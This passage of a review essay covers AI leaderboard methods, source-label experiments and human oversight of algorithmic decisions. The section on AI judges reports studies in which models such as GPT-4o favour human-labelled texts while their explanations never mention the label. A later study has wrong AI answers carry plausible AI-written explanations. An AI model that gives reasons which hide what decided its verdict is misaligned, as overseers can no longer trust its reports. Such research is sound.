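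Arena has also trained a model on millions of human votes to judge as voters do. Since July 2026, it has used this method, called AutoEval, to give new models a provisional score within an hour, before enough people have voted. The trained model votes on the new model's answers, and the usual formula combines these votes with people's votes on other models. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between the provisional scores and the later scores from live votes. The method chose the better of two models more than 90 percent of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points, but below about 5 points even live votes could not separate them.

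AutoEval suggests that the ranking depends more on what a judge values than on whether the judge is human. Because voters' tastes change, AutoEval also has to keep up with them and cannot replace them permanently.

### When the calculation changes

A change in the calculation, such as how it treats ties, can also reorder models even if every vote stays the same. Arena's formula in effect counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, while another method the platform has suggested drops ties.

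| Model | Wins against C | Losses | Ties | Lead over C, counting ties | Lead over C, dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| B | 62 | 38 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Model B ranks first if ties count, and model A ranks first if they don't. Neither method is simply correct, because a tie might mean that two models are equally good, or only that the question was too easy to separate them.

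A model's rank can change just because a site reports ranks differently. Until November 2025, LMArena showed the best rank that each model's confidence interval allowed. This favoured new models, which have few votes and therefore wide intervals. LMArena then switched to ranking by score, with a separate range of plausible ranks. In its example, a model with the third-highest score could plausibly rank anywhere from second to fifth. The old method would have listed it second, but the new one lists it third.

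Some rankings are so close that a few votes decide them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes was enough in historical data from Chatbot Arena.

| Data | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human users | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 |
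| MT-bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 |

In the two votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula gives a model that leads another by 600 points a 97 percent chance of winning, so one defeat cancels out about 32 wins. Without the two defeats, this version overtook another version of GPT-4 that had been first.

This was a search for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions were also nearly tied. Basketball ratings can be fragile too, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more fragile rankings. MT-bench was much less fragile with either kind of judge, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to its carefully designed questions and expert voters. The confidence intervals that interviewees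 requested would address most of this problem by showing users that first and second place were practically tied.

In DSArena's published figures, changing the judge affected the order of the twelve models far more than changing the calculation did. Ranking the models by the percentage of comparisons they won, instead of by Bradley–Terry ratings, swaps sixth place with seventh and ninth with tenth. The correlation between those two rankings is about 0.99, compared with 0.46 to 0.64 when an AI judge replaces the human voters. This contrast is rough and somewhat unfair, because the rankings by AI judges rest on only 500 comparisons and a larger change of formula might have moved more models.

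The calculation can also take into account who is judging. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a formula that estimates each AI judge's reliability along with the models' ratings. Such a formula could reduce the effect of a poor judge, but if most judges share a bias, it might rate them as more reliable because of it.

### What leaderboards disclose

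Arena now publishes more about its calculation than about its judges. It released its ranking code as *Arena-Rank* in December 2025 and has logged changes to its method since July 2025. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a public rating. Arena releases only part of its voting data, so outsiders can check the method more easily than they can reproduce the current ranking.

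Arena's FAQ describes the voters only as a worldwide community that includes students, developers and everyday users. That would not satisfy the four interviewees who wanted to know who votes, one of whom worried about regional and cultural bias. In August 2026 Arena added task categories and costs, which had also been requested, to its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

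Sites that use AI judges can name them, which is easier than describing millions of anonymous voters. Arena labels its provisional scores "AutoEval". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, mostly uses fixed tests but scores one set of 220 professional tasks by comparing answers in pairs. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was originally the only judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a panel of judges and names the model that anchors the scale at 1,600 points. A panel makes the ranking less dependent on one company's model, but in Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of five AI judges matched the human ranking less closely than the best single judges did.

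Disclosure also has to cover the companies whose models compete. One interviewee mentioned that Meta had tested many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and entered one that differed substantially from the public release. Arena's policy now requires companies to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they will publish, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Companies may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately.

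Arena's income is a further concern because, as its FAQ confirms, it sells evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this paid service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year and that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. One of the eight interviewees was worried about conflicts of interest in how leaderboards are run. Public code partly addresses this worry by letting outsiders check how votes become ratings, but not how Arena chose which votes to collect. The policy does set out how often different models appear and says that the formula corrects for this.

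## Identical text with different source labels

Arena hides the models' names until people have voted so that a famous name can't influence the vote. To measure that influence, researchers show people the same text and change only the source label, which says who or what produced it. Such experiments can show whether people rely on a source's authority instead of evidence.

Most experiments that give identical text different source labels present the source as an author or adviser, not a judge. The readers do the judging and can ignore a comment they doubt, whereas a loan applicant cannot ignore a refusal. Mok and colleagues' loan experiment, which credited the same assessments to an analyst or a model, is one of the few exceptions. The other experiments provide little evidence about fairness or appeals. Their findings on how a label changes the scrutiny people give to someone's reasoning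 may still apply to judges, since judges give reasons too.

### Faulty arguments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?* (January 2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because the tradition has saved lives. Each of four groups saw all the comments labeled with one source: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from an AI. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5, and at the end rated their trust in the commenter on the same scale.

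| Label | Trust in the commenter | Rated logic of the flawed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

The human label raised trust by 0.86 points compared with no label, while the AI label made no significant difference (+0.10 points). Having no label may not be a neutral baseline, because readers in 2026 who see no name may already suspect an AI. Users of Ozanne and colleagues' simulated social network may have done the same when a moderation notice did not name a moderator.

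The label affected ratings of logic only when the logic was bad. Participants rated the sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label. A fallacy lowered a comment's rating by about 1.4 points without a label, but by only about 0.5 under the human label. People who were told that a human wrote the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They were just as confident in their ratings as people who were told that an AI wrote them. Nahar and colleagues infer that the human label encouraged people to read less critically.

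The two mixed labels are hard to compare with hybrid decisions. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. They trusted text labelled "AI with human assistance" only slightly more than text attributed to AI alone (3.06 against 2.93). In the court experiments, by contrast, letting a human make the final decision removed most or all of the gap between human and machine. This may be because people credit an author for having the ideas and a judge for making the final decision.

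Each participant read instructions about the label beforehand and then saw it 32 times, so the label was far more prominent than an ordinary byline. The effect on trust could be smaller on a real news site, where people glance at a name once.

### The label and the real author

Nahar and colleagues kept the text the same, so they could not compare the effect of a label with that of a change in the text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both the label and the text. They took professionals' answers to health questions and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. They labelled each answer as coming from human professionals or from AI, regardless of its real source. Participants did not know that the labels could be false. They answered 13 questions about each text, and the average gave a trust score from 1 to 5.

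| Comparison | Laboratory (40 people) | Online (142 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the language model | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| Text by professionals | 3.62 | 3.89 |
| Label naming professionals | 3.80 | 4.04 |
| Label naming AI | 3.67 | 3.82 |

In the laboratory, the text affected trust more than its label did. People trusted the model's text 0.23 points more than the professionals' text, while a human label added 0.13 points. Online, the label had the larger effect, at 0.22 points compared with 0.08 for the text.

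The studies' different designs probably explain part of the reversal. In the laboratory, everyone read both kinds of text under both labels. Online, each person read texts from only one kind of author but saw both labels, so the label was the only difference they could notice. Nagtegaal's results for complex tasks also depended on whether people saw the alternatives side by side. The researchers did not test whether the effects of text and label differed, and with 40 people a difference of 0.10 points could easily be due to chance.

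In both experiments, people rated the model's answers highest when they were labeled as coming from professionals. Participants liked the simple language and clear structure that they associated with AI, but some trusted professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform. A label can suggest this accountability without providing it. The participants were mostly young (91 percent of the online group were under 35) and may be unusually comfortable with AI.

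### Where readers look

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, used eye tracking to examine how people use such labels. They counted fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. Readers looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that people spent less time reading text labeled as human. People may treat a human label as a reason to stop checking, and an AI label may prompt them to examine the content.

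The trust averages in this paper are identical to those of the 40 laboratory participants in the 2025 health study, so they do not independently confirm that labels affect trust. In the 2025 analysis of eye movements, how long people looked at the label depended on who had really written the answer, although nobody had told them who that was. They were apparently responding to something in the text as well as to the label.

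### When an AI label lowers trust

In many earlier experiments, people responded clearly less favorably when told that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the paintings were labeled as AI-made.

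The mixed results may partly depend on whether people think they are seeing both human and AI text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of a human or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles came from each. The health participants saw both labels, which fits this account. But each of Nahar and colleagues' participants saw only one label, and text labeled as human still scored 0.76 points higher than text labeled as AI. Perhaps people now assume that any comment section contains some AI text, even when an experimenter doesn't suggest it.

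Readers may not react to AI at all when a text has no source label. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that people trusted AI-altered and human-written posts about equally, and 96 percent said they judged posts by their content. Those who said they judged by whether a post "sounded like AI" rated the altered posts lower, but participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying them.

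More detailed labels do not necessarily increase trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a news experiment in which some readers saw a detailed disclosure about the use of AI, human oversight and accountability. They checked sources more often but reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe, even though participants said they preferred detail. Organisations that advertise human oversight to gain trust may therefore lose it, because the same notice also draws attention to the AI. The disclosure covered both, so the experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning oversight alone.

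### Sounding like an expert

Readers can infer who wrote a text from its style as well as from its label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, separated these two cues. They wrote financial advice in the neutral style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a certified planner and the chatty style of an online community, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Of their 285 American participants, 100 saw correct labels, 92 saw none and 93 saw wrong ones, such as planner-style advice credited to an AI.

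Style affected more of the ratings than the label did. Compared with the AI style, the planner's style made the advice seem clearer, better reasoned and more relevant (by 0.33 standard deviations), less likely to mislead or cause harm (0.25), and more likely to come from a knowledgeable source (0.14). Compared with no label, an "Expert" label raised the source's perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and the rating for clarity, reasoning and relevance by 0.19. The AI label did not significantly change any of these ratings.

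The planner's style and the expert label each raised trust by about 0.18 standard deviations, but only the effect of style was significant. Every participant saw all three styles, while the comparison between a label and no label was between different groups of people, which is less precise. The expert label may matter as much as the expert style, but the study was too small to be sure.

Participants who saw no labels could presumably also guess the source of a text from its style. When three annotators tried to identify the style of each text without seeing its label, they were right 92 percent of the time. The recognizable style also limits what the health study can show about content, since part of the model's advantage there may have come from how it wrote.

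At the end, participants ranked all three versions of the advice for a new scenario. Overall, 47 percent ranked the planner's style first, as did 48 percent of those who saw no labels. Only 7.0 percent said the source had influenced their ranking, while 66 percent mentioned clear reasoning. Even if that 7.0 percent had all seen labels, they would make up only about a tenth of the participants who did. These answers may be accurate, since the labels did not detectably change the rankings. But people can be unaware of what influenced them, so asking them is a poor way to find out.

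### AI judges and their unstated reasons

Researchers can test directly whether an AI judge's stated reasons include what decided its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six AI judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. Each judge chose the better item in a pair and briefly explained why. The prompt included a sentence about who had written each item. The researchers then swapped these sentences and asked again. A judge that considered only the items themselves would make the same choice both times.

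The table shows the results for the creative texts when one label named a human and the other a language model. The shift, in percentage points, is how often the judge chose the first text when it had the human label minus how often the judge chose it when the labels were swapped.

| AI judge | Shift towards the human label | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
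| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |

For GPT-4o, a shift of 16 points means that swapping the labels changed its choice in at least 16 of the 100 pairs, yet none of the explanations mentioned the label.

Labels had less effect on the factual answers, where GPT-4o shifted only 6 points towards the human label. When the other answer was labelled as coming from an "unknown source", a human label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 7 points and an expert label by 18. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that AI judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for the top of that order comes mainly from GPT-4o, and the preference for a language model over an unknown source was only 2 to 4 points in the two judges for which they report it.

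The prompt gave the judges little reason to mention the labels, because it asked for a brief explanation and told them to consider correctness and clarity. But this does not fully explain why they left them out. When the labels described authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen mentioned the authors' education in 76 percent of its explanations for the factual answers. It seems either to have treated education as an acceptable reason for a verdict and human authorship as one to leave out, or not to have detected the influence of authorship at all.

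Newer models can also favour a human label. Sun, Wu and colleagues gave eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same task as their human participants. All eight rated health answers as more trustworthy under a human label, and most of the differences were significant. In the open models examined internally, the probabilities were spread more evenly over the possible scores when the label named an AI, which suggests that the models were less certain. These models also gave more weight to each word of the label than to each word of the answer. But they gave the most weight to a meaningless placeholder label, so the weight on a label does not measure trust in it.

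Nahar and colleagues found much less sensitivity to labels when they gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments and labels as their human participants. The models' ratings of logic barely changed with the label. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured human labels on health answers, so the task probably explains the difference. It can be reasonable to trust a health answer more because a professional wrote it, especially if the reader cannot check the facts, but an argument's validity does not depend on who makes it. The models' ratings were more consistent with this than the human ratings were.

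An AI judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what decided its verdict. Someone who read only GPT-4o's explanations would have concluded that the labels had no effect. Swapping the labels and asking the AI again reveals their influence, and removing them, as Han and Kim did with the models' names, prevents it. Checking a human official is harder, because an official who has already seen a case will probably remember it. Researchers can instead give the same file to different officials under different labels. This can show that a label affects officials in general, but not whether it decided a particular case.

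## Human adjustment of predictions: more use, less accuracy

In the label experiments, people only rated a text. Other experiments give people a prediction, pay them for accuracy, and record whose prediction they choose and how they change it. These experiments can show whether a human role makes a result better as well as more acceptable.

### Choosing a model over a stranger

In September and October 2021, Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a human in the loop*, 2024) paid 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person who had done the task earlier. They knew that both sources were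 off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers selected predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

One group of 108 people had to submit whatever prediction they received. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked, which is a form of advisory control. People who could not change the prediction chose the model 66 percent of the time, and those who could change it chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

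So people do not always prefer a human judge, even when a human would do equally well. But the human here was an anonymous stranger, and 62 percent of participants were science or technology students. Even these participants thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions (75 on a scale from 0 to 100).

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found a similar preference in an earlier set of experiments. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them guess again. The advice was an average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either an algorithm or other people. They measured the weight each person gave the advice as the fraction of the distance they moved towards it. Someone who first guesses 183 and then 175 has moved 8 of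 the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.4. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from people.

In another of these experiments, 88 percent of participants preferred to stake their bonus on a model's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66 percent preferred the model's estimate to their own. However, the instructions described the model as "sophisticated" and the work of "thoughtful analysts", with no similar praise for the other participant. Sele and Chugunova described their two sources in similar terms, which may be one reason they found a weaker preference.

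All these participants were using advice to predict students' scores, and none of them was being judged. They wanted an accurate number because they were paid for accuracy, but a refused loan applicant may also want reasons, respect and a chance to object. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the related criticism that research on human oversight usually studies the operator rather than the person affected. A preference for algorithmic advice is therefore weak evidence that people will accept being judged by an algorithm.

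### Any control at all

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) used the test-score task to test what would persuade people to rely on an imperfect model. Participants learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between its predictions and their own. In the first study, 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

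The second study varied how much participants could change the model's predictions. The model was chosen by 71 percent of participants when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent when the limit was 5 and 68 percent when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can only slightly improve a prediction that is typically off by 17.5. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result, even when it was too little to correct a serious mistake.

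Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They showed half the participants charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. The charts made little difference, as 64 percent of the people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but letting people change the result clearly increased use of the model more than showing them the calculation did.

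| Experiment | Alternative to the model | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | Own predictions | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | Own predictions | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own predictions | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's predictions | 66% | 73% |

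### Why the adjustments did not help

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust the predictions changed 63 percent of them. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not make changes (p = 0.04), a small increase in error of about 3 percent. Yet the people who made changes were more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, against 41).

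Participants also adjusted the least accurate predictions less often and by smaller amounts. About a quarter of the predictions missed by at least 26 percentiles, which Sele and Chugunova counted as a large error. Participants changed 60 percent of these predictions and 64 percent of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the predictions with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

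An example shows why this pattern reduces accuracy. Suppose a reviewer moves a prediction by 10 percentiles without knowing which direction is right. If the prediction missed by 30, it will now miss by either 20 or 40, which averages to no change. If it missed by only 3, it will now miss by 7 or 13, so the change makes it worse in either direction. On average, a reviewer who cannot tell good predictions from bad ones therefore increases the small errors without reducing the large ones.

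Participants had little chance of telling the model's large errors from its small ones, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used and received no feedback. A large error mostly meant that a student had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. The experiment shows only that human review fails when the reviewer has no information beyond what the model uses.

Participants who changed a prediction moved it about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the model than when it came from a person, although the numbers were nearly identical. This is a small case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

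Letting people adjust a model's predictions can improve accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the model. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model's predictions were more accurate than those who could not, because more of them used the model. The third study separated the effect of adjustment on accuracy from its effect on use. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned the methods, and people who could freely change the model's predictions were less accurate than the model alone. In the second round, people chose their own method.

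| Method chosen in the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

Letting people make only limited changes therefore led them to accept the model with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a way to get people to use a good model, but it would be a poor form of oversight, because someone who can move a prediction by only 10 percentiles cannot correct one that is wrong by 40.

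### Visible and effective oversight

Human oversight can be visible to the people affected without improving the decisions. In the court and agency experiments, even an official who seldom looked at the case reassured people. Those experiments measured approval, while Sele and Chugunova measured accuracy. Together, the results suggest that an organisation could win trust by adding a person who makes its decisions no better, or slightly worse.

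Ben Green thinks that many laws encourage people to adjust algorithmic predictions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that these policies therefore offer false security, letting governments adopt faulty or controversial tools without fixing them and letting agencies and vendors blame the staff who use them. In his example from Detroit, officials blamed police work after a facial recognition error led to a wrongful arrest.

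Green considers ways to improve oversight but doubts that they are enough. One is cognitive forcing, in which the software makes reviewers think for themselves before relying on its answer. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

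Experiments on courts and agencies support the argument's claim that a nominal human role can make an algorithm look legitimate. Sele and Chugunova's results support its claim that reviewers can fail, but their participants were students predicting test scores, not trained officials. None of these experiments tested whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools. The nearest evidence is the 7-point rise in the share of people choosing the model, and that model was no worse than the alternative.

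### Operators who absorb the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) draws on accidents to argue that a human operator can similarly protect a technical system's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started it.

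Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose of the stalling plane when they needed to lower it. They had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and the airline had not yet replaced the sensors, which had a known icing problem. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car did not work while Uber's software was driving.

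Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault, and because the public heard about the accidents only after long inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they seem to have had a chance to intervene.

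Elish's cases show that this can happen but not how often, and in two of them the operators did make serious mistakes. The discrimination studies by Bigman and colleagues, in which an algorithm drew less anger than a person, are consistent with this. However, none of those studies included a person supervising the algorithm, so they did not test whether a supervisor would be blamed. If so, the public would have someone to blame, but that kind of accountability would not ensure that anyone could correct the decision.

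### When reviewers catch errors

One could reply to Green that oversight can work if reviewers have enough time, the authority to overrule the machine, and information of their own. Sele and Chugunova's participants had the authority but lacked the information. Many real reviewers lack time. Green said this was true of the people who review Google's automated bans on Gmail accounts, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

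Having their own information is not always enough for people to correct a wrong prediction. The 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They could see each image and were free to disagree. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

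| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Experts can also rely too little on advice. In a study by Logg and colleagues, 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to any advice when answering forecasting questions. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the same advice from an algorithm.

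The direction of the error matters too. In the preregistered 2026 experiment *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, they corrected it less fully if they thought an AI had given it, and their marks were 22 percent further from the right one than if they thought a person had given it. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

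*EduPanel* (2026) reports more encouraging results from experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They rejected 29 percent of planted 2-point errors, 41 percent of 3-point errors and 55 percent of 4-point errors. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, these experts were better at spotting larger errors, probably because they could compare the rating with the lesson. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent).

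Overall, the experts rejected 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. Reviewers with those rates would be a poor safeguard for an accurate system. If 20 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, they would catch about 9 of them and object to about 98 correct ones. If every objection reversed a decision, review would add more errors than it removed unless the system was wrong in more than about 19 percent of cases. An agency might still want such review if missed errors did much more damage than false alarms, or if a second person examined each objection. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers told workshop participants that oversight is difficult because organisations use AI only for tasks it does very well, which makes its mistakes hard to detect.

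*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helps reviewers check whether creditors have met the legal requirements to win by default when a debtor does not respond. The assistant cited the evidence for its answers, so reviewers could check them against the documents. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 percent to roughly 94 percent, and most of the checks took less time. Because the study compared people who had the assistant with people who did not, it shows that AI can improve human review but leaves open whether the reviewers were more accurate than the AI alone.

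In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. With the usual long log of its steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Confidence also rose without accuracy in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, so asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor test of oversight. Warnings may be more useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

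The same paper notes that European laws call for human supervision without defining adequate supervision. An agency could test its supervision by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The results of these experiments may therefore not carry over to an office where reviewers see hundreds of cases a week and rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

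## What an explanation should say about the judge and the calculation

Reviewers can correct a decision only if they learn something the program missed, and the person who received the decision often knows it. A refused loan applicant usually knows their own income better than the bank does. Whether they speak up depends partly on what the bank tells them. Organisations often explain automated decisions for a different reason, to win trust, but people can understand a calculation well without trusting it any more than before.

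### Understanding without trust

In August 2018, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019) told American online workers that an algorithm decided who got into a master's programme. The algorithm weighted fifteen facts about each applicant, such as test scores, and added them up. One group saw only a list of the facts. The other four groups either browsed fixed examples or could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Two of these four groups also saw a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up. All 199 participants then took a 12-question quiz on how the algorithm worked.

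| What participants saw | Quiz score (of 12) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed examples and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable details | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable details and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

The paper's text describes all four interfaces as improvements on the list, but its figures show no significant gain for fixed examples alone. None of the interfaces significantly changed trust, though with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a half-point gain in trust. Still, the people who understood the algorithm best trusted it about as much as those who had only read a list.

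Participants' comments suggest why. One thought the algorithm was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted someone who could recognise an exception, or an admissions officer they could "sell" their case to. They were objecting to the judge, and a bar chart of the calculation does not address that objection.

The experiment's design may also have kept trust low. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three of the facts so that participants could not answer the quiz from common sense, and one person complained that these "mystery variables" had a lot of weight. The explanations made that weight easier to notice. In Schoeffer and colleagues' loan experiment, which hid no such names, fuller explanations did raise trustworthiness somewhat. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which covers loan approval, medical diagnosis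 and other settings, found that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the context and the user.

### When people would give up an explanation

How much people value an explanation also depends on the kind of decision. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing a policy problem. The jurors chose between an AI system that was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation, one that was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one that was less accurate but gave a full explanation. The table shows their votes.

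| Decision | Most accurate, no explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Recruitment | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Criminal justice | 8 | 13 | 15 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy could save lives. In the other cases, many thought an explanation would help people improve their prospects and help staff find biases in the system. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up, but this comparison fits only the patient who gets the kidney. A patient who was passed over might want to know why, just as refused applicants do.

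The votes are only a rough guide. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three. The researchers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real systems may not require a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The juries did not discuss loans. Recruitment is probably the closest comparison, since it also involves an organisation turning down an applicant, and 27 of the 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation in that case.

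### Good explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also support unwarranted trust in a result. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 test questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but had plausible explanations written by the AI. Participants rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 7 and named the main basis for their rating.

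| Basis for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

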